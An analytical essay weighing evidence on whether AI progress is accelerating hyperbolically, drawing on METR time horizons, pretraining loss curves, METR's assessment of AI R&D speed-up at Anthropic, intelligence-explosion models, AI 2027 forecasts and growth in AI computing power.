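Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results for 26 AI models to test whether equal proportional increases in time horizon are equally hard to achieve. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian instead allowed difficulty to follow any smooth, non-decreasing curve, the same for every AI. The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to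 a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

They checked the new curve by leaving out whole families of related tasks and predicting the results. It was more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures, mostly because it gave better estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

A flat stretch can produce a burst of growth without any change in the pace of progress. At the horizon, difficulty equals ability, so f(ln h) = a. If ability grows at a constant rate k, differentiating gives f'(ln h)·g = k, and therefore

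g = k/f'(ln h)

The horizon grows fastest where f is flattest. Suppose that steady progress normally doubles the horizon every 5 months, but f is a fifth as steep as usual between 2 and 30 minutes. The horizon then doubles every month in that range and crosses it in about 4 months instead of 20. A forecaster who fitted a curve around the start of this speedup would see superexponential growth.

This probably doesn't explain why the published horizons have grown faster since 2024. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the AI models' estimated abilities without converting them into time. The logarithms of METR's horizons matched the rescaled abilities almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's plot may therefore be a better record of ability than of time, and the plot of abilities also bends upward.

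METR's tasks end at 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why f should stay straight beyond that. If f had a new flat or steep stretch there, the trend would change again.

### How a horizon can become infinite

One argument for hyperbolic growth doesn't depend on curve fitting. Here the horizon is the length of the longest task at which AI is more reliable than people. If AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, the horizon will be infinite. It is finite today, so it would have to become infinite at some date in between, whereas an exponential is finite at every date.

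A simple model makes this concrete. Toby Ord's constant-hazard model, which Jacob Hilton of the research group ARC discusses, treats a long task as a series of short steps that an AI must all get right. If the AI fails at a constant rate λ per hour, it completes a task of L hours with probability e^(−λL). Let people succeed with probability e^(−(c + μL)). Here μ is their own hourly failure rate, and c covers mistakes that don't depend on length, such as misreading the instructions. The AI is more reliable as long as λL is less than c + μL, which gives a horizon of

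H = c/(λ − μ)

Now let the AI improve steadily, with λ falling by k each year and reaching μ at the date ts. Then λ − μ = k(ts − t), and

H = c/(k(ts − t))

This is the simple hyperbola. In the table, c is 0.1, people fail at a rate of 1% an hour, and the AI's rate starts at 6% and falls by one percentage point a year.

| Year | AI's failure rate per hour | Horizon compared with people | 50% horizon |
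|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| 2 | 4% | 3.3 hours | 17 hours |
| 4 | 2% | 10 hours | 35 hours |
| 4.5 | 1.5% | 20 hours | 46 hours |
| 5 | 1% | infinite | 69 hours |

In year 5, the AI's failure rate falls by the usual amount and reaches the human rate. The result also holds if the decline isn't linear. If the failure rate λ halves at regular intervals, the 50% horizon, ln 2/λ, grows exponentially forever, but the horizon compared with people still becomes infinite when λ reaches the human rate, μ. Any smooth decline is nearly straight close to that date, so the growth of the horizon compared with people looks hyperbolic.

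METR's horizon requires a fixed 50% success rate, rather than a better rate than people achieve. The AI 2027 forecasters acknowledged that the horizon might never become infinite under this definition. Hilton adds that no practical system is perfectly reliable. A system that succeeds at 99% of million-year tasks will surely succeed at a smaller share of ten-million-year tasks, so its 50% horizon is finite. One of the AI 2027 authors called this the main reason to doubt a singularity in finite time, but found it odd that the best possible intelligence would almost always fail at tasks of some length.

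An AI's time horizon also depends on which people it is compared with. Hilton notes that a randomly chosen person probably couldn't solve an International Mathematical Olympiad problem in any amount of time, so by that standard an AI that can solve one already has an infinite horizon. Hilton prefers to use the time taken by people competent at each task, which is closer to METR's practice.

### Hilton's objection to superexponential fits

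Even if horizons must accelerate eventually, past data may not show when. In 2025, soon after the release of GPT-5, Hilton argued that a forecaster should give a superexponential fit to METR's data no more than about 5% of the weight. Hilton attributed the steeper trend over the preceding year to a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning that couldn't last. A new technique might cause another burst, but the shape of the current one was no evidence of how often bursts happen.

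Hilton also had a theoretical reason to expect an exponential. A task twice as long gives a model feedback half as often, so training for it should take about twice as much computing power. If computing power grows exponentially, so should the horizon. Hilton advised forecasting one year ahead by extending an exponential fitted to the last year of data, and five years ahead by extending one fitted to the last five years, with wide margins of error in both cases.

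The AI 2027 author who replied mostly agreed about the data. The forecast had originally given equal weight to exponential and superexponential growth, but its reasons were conceptual. People who can carry out very long projects have general skills, such as planning and correcting their own errors, and need few new skills for even longer projects. The author found it very implausible that going from projects of one million years to ten million should take as much progress as going from one hour to ten.

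Hilton wasn't persuaded, because combining ten intricate million-year projects into one may be hard in itself. The same reasoning would imply that raising a chess program's rating from 3400 to 3500 is easier than raising it from 2400 to 2500, which Hilton says isn't the case. The author answered that 3400 is far beyond any human player and perhaps near the limit of the game, whereas the forecast was about matching the best people.

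The dispute is about the shape of f for very long tasks. If each doubling of task length is 10% easier than the last, as in one branch of the AI 2027 model, an AI whose ability grows steadily achieves each doubling in 10% less time than the one before, and its horizon follows a hyperbola. If every doubling is equally hard, the same steady growth gives an exponential. Nobody has tested tasks this long, so both sides are relying on intuition. Kwa thinks there is a good argument for eventual superexponential growth, and says that changing only the parameter for how much easier each doubling gets moves the AI 2027 team's date for a fully automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

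Hilton has since become less sure of the theoretical argument, writing in autumn 2026 that horizons in formal mathematics appeared to have grown faster than exponentially. Careful measurements confirming this, Hilton wrote, would be substantial evidence against the argument. Its weak point was the assumption that a task's length for people is proportional to its length for an AI. Such measurements would be difficult, partly because developers announce the problems their models solve but not all the ones they attempt.

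A commenter replied that the mathematics version of the ECI showed no obvious superexponential trend. Hilton answered that it didn't have to, because a straight line on the ECI might correspond to exponential growth in AI working time and faster-than-exponential growth in human working time.

### Does ability have a natural scale?

Gregory Lewis, whose critique Nguyen and Fithian cite, goes further, arguing that no measure of AI capability has a natural scale. A pupil who gets six answers right out of ten isn't 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four. The distances between ECI values depend on the assumption that benchmark scores follow a logistic curve in ability, and other S-shaped curves would fit the scores about as well. The difference between two chess ratings has a precise meaning, but only as the odds of one player beating the other.

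Treating ability as proportional to time horizon leads to strange conclusions. For example, the upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which more than doubled the horizon, would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the trend may be exponential mostly because the time people need for a task rises exponentially as it gets harder for them. Ability would then be growing steadily while the horizon grows exponentially.

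Lewis also offers a possible explanation for the apparent acceleration of both the horizon and the ECI in 2024. METR's test set combines very short tasks with longer ones, and the longer ones probably separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. A model improving at a constant pace would then appear to speed up as it moved from the short tasks to the longer ones, which happened around 2024. The ECI benchmarks released since 2024 also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. WeirdML, a single benchmark, showed no acceleration.

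Lewis considers this evidence far from conclusive, but it makes the agreement between the two measures less convincing, since the same distortion may affect both. The near-perfect match between METR's horizons and Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates doesn't rule out this distortion, because their model also assumes that all tasks separate AI models equally sharply.

### Judging a scale by what it predicts

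The best answer to Lewis is that a scale can be useful without being natural, and that we can judge how useful it is by its predictions. For time horizons, Nguyen and Fithian propose checking whether human time predicts which tasks an AI will fail, and whether multiplying that time by a given factor means the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale. METR's software tasks pass the first check overall but fail the second between 2 and 30 minutes.

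Other kinds of work fail the first check. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success doesn't fall as human working time rises. Current models finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. A time horizon for such work would predict almost nothing. Even where horizons make sense, they differ greatly between fields. METR found they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks.

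The ECI summarises benchmark results well but is a less reliable guide to office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The Remote Labor Index is closer to paid work, and Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on it to correlate with economic usefulness. But they don't think a high score would mean that AI could do a whole job, because the index's projects are self-contained and clearly specified.

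A measure can also rank models correctly but misstate the gaps between them. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models, which averaged 3.3%. The automated judge then ranked newer models in nearly the right order, but it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.3%. A forecaster using the automated scores would have seen about a fivefold improvement instead of a twofold one.

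Forecasters can compare scales by extending a straight line on each and converting the results to the same units. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. Another half-year at the same average pace would bring it to about 60% if the score rises linearly in percentage points, and to about 78% if it rises linearly in log-odds. Extending the logarithm of the score gives about 160%, which is impossible. By May 2027, new results should show which of the other two forecasts was closer.

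## Is the recent acceleration in AI a sign of hyperbolic growth?

Measurements up to early December 2026 show that AI progress has sped up, and AI itself probably caused part of the increase. That isn't enough to make growth hyperbolic. Hyperbolic growth requires a growth rate that keeps rising, but the public data mostly show only one rise at each developer, which a delayed improvement or a new training method could also produce.

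### What each reading predicts

Suppose that a developer's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by 15 points in one year and by 30 in the next. If each point is a fixed proportional gain in ability, a straight line on the index is exponential growth. The change of pace could then be any of these:

- A one-off step. An overdue improvement added 15 extra points and won't happen again, so growth returns to 15 points a year.
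- A lasting steeper line. Growth stays at 30 points a year, which is still exponential, at twice the old rate.
- Feedback. Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, so the pace goes on rising.

With the mild feedback in the table, the yearly gain in ability doubles every year, but ability is finite at every date. With strong feedback, ability follows a hyperbola. If the growth rate doubles halfway through a record, the hyperbola through the record's start, middle and end becomes infinite after the middle by 1.62 times half the record's length. Half of this record is one year, so the hyperbola becomes infinite 0.62 years, or 7.4 months, after the record ends.

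| Further gain, in points | After 3 months | After 6 months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off step | 3.8 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Steeper line | 7.5 | 15 | 30 |
| Yearly gain doubles every year | 11.4 | 24.9 | 60 |
| Hyperbola | 16.2 | 51.6 | infinite |

Half a year of precise scores would be enough to identify this hyperbola easily. Telling the step from the steeper line takes longer, because the two differ by less than 4 points after three months.

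### OpenAI's pretraining losses

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning trains it to complete tasks. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.904 means a typical P of e^(−0.904), or 40%, and a loss of 0.761 means 47%.

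In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same unseen text from its codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses, with a break between them. Before February 2026, the loss fell by 0.022 per year. Afterwards, it fell by 0.156 per year, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

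A loss can't run to infinity, but it can still reveal explosive growth in whatever drives it down. The usual scaling laws have the form

L = E + kC^(−α)

where L is the loss, E is a floor that no model can beat, and C is effective computing power, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If C grows exponentially at a rate n, the loss falls by αn(L − E) a year, so the fall gets slower as L approaches E. For the loss to fall seven times faster, n must be at least seven times as large for as long as the fast decline lasts.

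A loss that falls in a straight line therefore implies that C is accelerating. If L − E = m(ts − t), then C is proportional to 1/(ts − t)^(1/α), a hyperbola that becomes infinite when the loss reaches the floor, E. If the floor were 0.5, a loss of 0.761 would reach it in 1.7 years on the new line and in 12 years on the old one. But the real loss may well flatten long before then, and nine months of data aren't enough to distinguish a straight line from the start of a flattening curve.

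The measurements are also in doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test text is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the early progress and make the later speed-up look larger. But the token change couldn't produce a break in 2026, and Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact.

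### Why faster learning didn't speed up the ability scores

The bigger problem is that the losses of OpenAI's models are a poor guide to what the finished models can do. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives losses for several OpenAI models alongside their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
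| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025, the score rose by 22 points, or 24 a year, while the loss hardly changed. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by 0.141, but the score rose by only 17 points a year. The comparison is imperfect because the second period includes ten months before the break in the losses, but the scores show no sign of a sevenfold speed-up in ability.

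In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) explains part of the mismatch by pointing out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage behind most of the gains from GPT-4o to o3. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested a related hypothesis, which Techkoll summarises: models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning, and progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores without changing the loss.

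### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan also released Anthropic's own losses in the article. They were measured on different text, so their levels can't be compared with OpenAI's. These are some of the values 机器之心 lists.

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
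| Best internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the best internal model, it fell by 0.043 a year, about twice as fast. The speed-up is smaller among released models, because the best of them, Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237, about halfway between those of Mythos Preview and the internal model.

Ending with the internal model exaggerates the speed-up, because it compares released models at the start with an unreleased one at the end. Anthropic presumably also had better unreleased models in April 2026. But the values above leave a gap between February 2025 and April 2026, and a burst of progress could have begun in that period. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference comes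 from earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

### METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace

The best evidence of feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For the assessment, a METR team worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal records of benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

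Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR fitted one trend to AECI scores from March 2024 to October 2025 and another to the scores since then. The later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR estimates a speed-up of about two times, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

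METR also guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors contributed in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

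When the analysis includes models from all developers, the speed-up falls to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

These numbers can't date a singularity. Suppose someone reads the whole speed-up as hyperbolic and compares the gain in the year to October 2026 with the gain in the year before. If the later gain is k times the earlier one, and T is the number of years from the middle of the record to the singularity, then

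T/(T − 1) = ((T + 1)/T)^k

For k = 2, the singularity comes 7.4 months after the end of the record, as in the table of predictions. For k = 1.3, T is 3.9 and the singularity comes in 2029. For k = 3, T is 1.19 and it comes around New Year 2027. METR considers all three values of k plausible.

Newer scores don't settle the matter either, because whether growth looks hyperbolic or exponential depends on which model the comparison starts from. 机器之心 gives AECI scores for three internal Anthropic models: 175.8 in August 2026, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. The gain from August to November is 10.5 points, which is closer to the hyperbola for k = 2 (about 12 points) than to exponential growth at a steady 30 points a year (7.5 points). The gain from September to November is 4.5 points, which is closer to exponential growth (5 points) than to the hyperbola (about 8 points).

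### Improvements that arrived together

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests an explanation for OpenAI's falling losses that requires no help from AI. OpenAI was widely known to have had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, almost exactly when the losses start to fall quickly, it had a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI could then use computing power it had been unable to exploit, in several successively larger training runs. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

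Other evidence supports this account. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, so the first part of the decline only brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached. Anthropic's losses, published after gw's comment, also fit, because Anthropic had no comparable stall and the decline in its loss has sped up much less.

If gw is right, the decline in loss should soon slow. OpenAI's loss fell by an average of 0.057 a year over the two and a half years from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, and once the backlog is used up, a pace near that is more likely than the recent 0.156 a year. The unreleased November model, at 0.732, is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra, which is about two months of progress at the faster pace. So there is no sign yet of the backlog running out, though a model finished shortly before the plot ends is only weak evidence about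 2027.

### One speed-up per developer

A different objection applies to the AECI result. In response to METR's report, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments on LessWrong, split the ECI record by developer. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, which produced the break that Epoch AI found at the first reasoning models. Anthropic's slope didn't change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each developer's progress was close to a straight line before and after its own break.

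The best score across all developers therefore didn't speed up twice, and it isn't growing four times as fast now as in early 2024. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's break may be the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's break to help from AI agents, which weren't good enough in 2024 to have caused it. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this account, because the earlier period already includes much of OpenAI's speed-up.

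METR would presumably answer that the causes changed over time. It accepts that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025 and argues that AI is the main reason progress is still fast a year later. But Anthropic redacted the reasons for that judgement. The loss curve offers some weak support, since reinforcement learning doesn't lower pretraining loss and Anthropic's loss may also have started falling faster.

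The Mythos Preview model scored well above the earlier trend, but *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the identifiable gains came from human research, without significant help from AI. At least one large part of the speed-up was therefore a jump that AI didn't cause.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tried combining a step with a steeper line. METR's data rule out a step alone, but a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. If the new slope starts ten weeks after the model became available, to allow researchers time to make use of it, the ratio is 1.69. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old one. A series of lines, each steeper than the last, would amount to superexponential growth. But dprkay also warns that the error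 bars are very large and that the apparent pattern may be noise.

### How much faster would researchers have to work?

One way to test METR's 80% is to ask what it implies about people's work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does this in stages, starting from effective computing power, which is the product of hardware and software efficiency. The growth rates of the two add up. Let s be the share of past growth that came from software, and suppose that hardware keeps its old pace. For total growth to double, software progress must become m times as fast, where

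sm + (1 − s) = 2, so m = 1 + 1/s

The value of m is 3 if software supplied half of past growth and 2.5 if it supplied two thirds. This matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the speed-up is uncertain.

Cotra assumes that software progress grows with the square root of the product of labour and computing power for experiments. If that computing power stays on its old trend, labour must be worth 4 to 9 times as much to make progress 2 to 3 times as fast. Faster research also uses up good ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10 times. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that AI made their work about 12 times as fast.

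Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds such figures implausible, even though he had earlier endorsed METR's findings. If AI made every researcher 7 times as fast, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. The 98% figure assumes that research output grows with the square root of headcount. Matching a sevenfold speed-up without AI would then take 49 times as many people, so 1 in 49 of the researchers could do with AI what all of them do without it.

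OpenAI asked its researchers a version of this question, and the median researcher said they would give up 40% of headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same square-root rule, that implies a speed-up of √(1/0.6), or about 1.3 times. Tadepalli estimates that this would raise the overall pace of progress by only 10 to 12%. The comparison with GPT-5.2 leaves out whatever help that model already gave, and he thinks the true effect was somewhat larger.

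Tadepalli's alternative explanation is computing power for experiments, which METR didn't rule out as a cause. In a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth rate of this computing power makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic almost certainly bought more of it, since experiments are worth more when researchers can run more of them.

If the two effects multiply, the combined speed-up is about 1.4 (1.24 × 1.11). That is as large as METR's estimate for all developers and within the range it considers plausible for Anthropic, but well short of 2. AI could also still be one of the causes under Tadepalli's explanation. If Anthropic bought more computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, some of the resulting progress came from feedback, though this kind of feedback depends on how quickly the company can get more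 chips.

### How strong must the feedback be?

AI can speed up research without producing a hyperbola. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which the research organisation Forethought published in August 2026, the condition comes from a model of economic growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts with

A' = δL^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI software, and L is research labour. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. A positive β means that new ideas get harder to find. Once AI can do the research, labour is the number of AI researchers that the available computing power, C, can run, so L = CA. Substituting this gives

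A' = δC^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the hyperbolic rule with ε = λ − β. Growth runs to infinity if λ is greater than β, meaning that the gain from more researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the problems. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 15% (2^0.2), so the next doubling takes 13% less time. If β is 0.7, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and growth gradually slows. The paper notes that this describes an explosion in efficiency rather than in intelligence, though AI could also be improving its intelligence.

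The result depends on A having a power in the equation. For a general rule A' = f(A), each small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the total time to reach infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level A0 to infinity

There is a singularity only if this integral is finite. For f(A) = A ln A, substituting u = ln A turns it into the integral of 1/u, which grows without limit. Growth is then double-exponential and never becomes infinite:

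A = A0^(e^t)

Starting from 10, A would be about 520 after one unit of time and 24 million after two. Such growth could arise if each AI researcher's productivity were proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Only a narrow range of rules produces it, but the range widens once the model includes the time each round of improvement takes.

### Each round of improvement takes time

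Differential equations treat improvement as continuous, whereas developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help to build the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time is fixed, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, so ability at that date is finite however large each improvement is. A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period.

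Suppose that the first generation takes 6 months, each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, and each doubles ability. The singularity then comes after 6/(1 − 0.8) = 30 months. Now suppose that no generation can take less than a month. The first eight still follow the hyperbola and take about 25 months, during which ability grows 256-fold. After that, growth is exponential, with ability doubling every month, and by month 30 it has grown about 8,000-fold since the start instead of becoming infinite.

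Current cycles are much longer than that. The largest pretraining runs take 3 to 4 months, according to outside estimates cited in gw, although developers can improve a model more quickly after pretraining. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that a superexponential period would probably end once developers could no longer shorten the cycle.

### Which links in the chain have got stronger

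Tom Davidson of Forethought breaks the feedback loop into three steps: a higher ECI score gives more research labour, more labour gives more total research effort, and more effort gives a higher ECI score. The question is whether this loop would keep accelerating if computing power stopped growing.

If doubling efficiency multiplies the value of research labour by 2^a, and doubling labour multiplies effective research effort by 2^b, then the exponent λ in the growth equation is ab. Hyperbolic growth requires ab to be greater than β. Cotra's square-root assumption makes b one half. If a is 1, β must then be below 0.5, which means ideas get harder to find only slowly. If a is 2, because better models are more skilled as well as cheaper to run, β only has to be below 1.

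Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers what the speed-up at Anthropic implies for each link:

- From ability to labour, the link looks much stronger than he had thought. The value of AI labour rose a great deal while the ECI score rose by only about two years' worth of earlier progress.
- From labour to effort, it looks slightly stronger. Progress sped up without faster growth in training computing power, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless. Computing power could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.
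- From effort to ability, it looks a bit stronger, since some progress apparently became easier for reasons unrelated to AI.

Davidson adds that anyone who doubts AI's contribution should conclude that progress has become easier, unless hiring or experiments also sped up. Tadepalli's argument about experiments falls under that exception. Davidson regards the report as moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion but says that it could still go either way, which seems about right. Computing power and staff were both growing during the speed-up, and under those conditions even a loop too weak to sustain itself would produce some acceleration, so the speed-up can't show that ab exceeds β.

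### From AI 2027 to the November forecast

The AI 2027 forecast of 2025 assumed hyperbolic growth in its superexponential branch. The time horizon for 80% success began at 15 minutes and doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The team based this assumption mainly on its intuition about the difficulty of long tasks, and modeled AI's speedup of research separately.

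Under the rule, the forecast depends surprisingly little on its target. One forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of work, and another thought it would need 10 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, these horizons are 10 and 16.3 doublings away.

| Target | With a steady doubling time | With doublings that shrink by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
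| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |

Raising the target 80-fold delays the superexponential forecast by only 8 months. titotal objected that the team had hardly any evidence for this particular curve and had at first given the 10% figure no margin of error. titotal also argued that a recent speed-up could just as well be a move to a faster exponential. The team had cited the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it, but titotal pointed out that a shrinking delay makes public progress look faster than the underlying progress, which weakens the case for acceleration. Lifland agreed to drop that argument and later let the 10% figure vary.

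In 2026 the team, now called the AI Futures Project, reduced its reliance on time horizons. It was unclear which horizon would be long enough for a fully automated coder, or whether any finite one would be. People also disagreed about how superexponential the trend should be, which made their forecasts differ enormously. The team preferred to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simple version of the model assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that the current uplift was 2, that the uplift minus 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would have an uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The team also added retraining time to its full model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

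METR's report changed the forecast within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from it that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, close to the 1.74 (2^0.8) that comes from crediting AI with 80% of a doubling on a log scale. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher, one that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

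| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of AI's help exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |

Only the last of these methods includes further feedback. The 2027 forecast doesn't depend on hyperbolic growth, because a steeper line that lasted would give nearly the same date. What happens after that date depends much more on the strength of the feedback.

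The February 2027 figure deserves the least weight. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of the factor reaching 1.7 by November 2026. Keeping only the runs that match therefore discards more than 96% of them, and those that remain tend to have unusually strong feedback. The mismatch may instead mean that the model is wrong or that METR's estimate is too high. Applying the same 80% share to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would put AI's contribution anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4. When Lifland and colleagues also required the factor to have been 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

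Tadepalli also argues that even if AI soon automates AI research, progress in other fields may depend on data that developers can't gather quickly. METR's report contains no evidence about that. He also points out that Google DeepMind has largely closed the gap in public models, although its results on research automation look less dramatic than Anthropic's. If feedback inside the leading companies were already decisive, a rival with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind.

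A deliberate pause may also make the next few data points hard to interpret. According to 机器之心, Anthropic said on 30 November that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. The delay would flatten the curve for a while whether the underlying growth was exponential, hyperbolic or already slowing.

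## Is growth in AI computing power levelling off?

Growth in AI computing power slowed sharply after a surge in 2023, but it has been fairly steady since 2024 and shows no clear sign of levelling off. Computing power is measured in a fixed unit, and adding more of it takes money, electricity and factory capacity. Forecasters can therefore estimate its limits from those inputs instead of inferring them from the shape of the growth curve.

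AI computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPU v7 can do about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so it counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI adds that growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. Any slowdown may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not yet appeared in the company's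 sales figures as of July 2026.

### Chips sold and chips in use

Quarterly sales are additions to the stock of chips, and the two can grow at different rates. Let X be the computing power of all chips sold to date and s the amount sold per year. Few AI chips have gone out of service, so X' = s, and the stock's relative growth rate is g = s/X. Writing h for the relative growth rate of sales, s'/s, and differentiating gives

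g' = s'/X − s²/X² = g(h − g)

The stock's growth rate therefore falls whenever it is above that of sales, even if sales are growing at a perfectly constant rate. To see how fast it falls, follow the reciprocal:

(1/g)' = −g'/g² = 1 − h(1/g)

So 1/g approaches 1/h, and the gap between them is multiplied by e^(−h) each year. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, h is 0.92 and the gap shrinks by 60% a year. If a surge leaves the stock growing fivefold a year, that pace falls to 3.0-fold after one year, 2.7-fold after two and 2.6-fold after three. On a log plot, the stock bends downward like a logistic curve even though nothing is limiting its growth.

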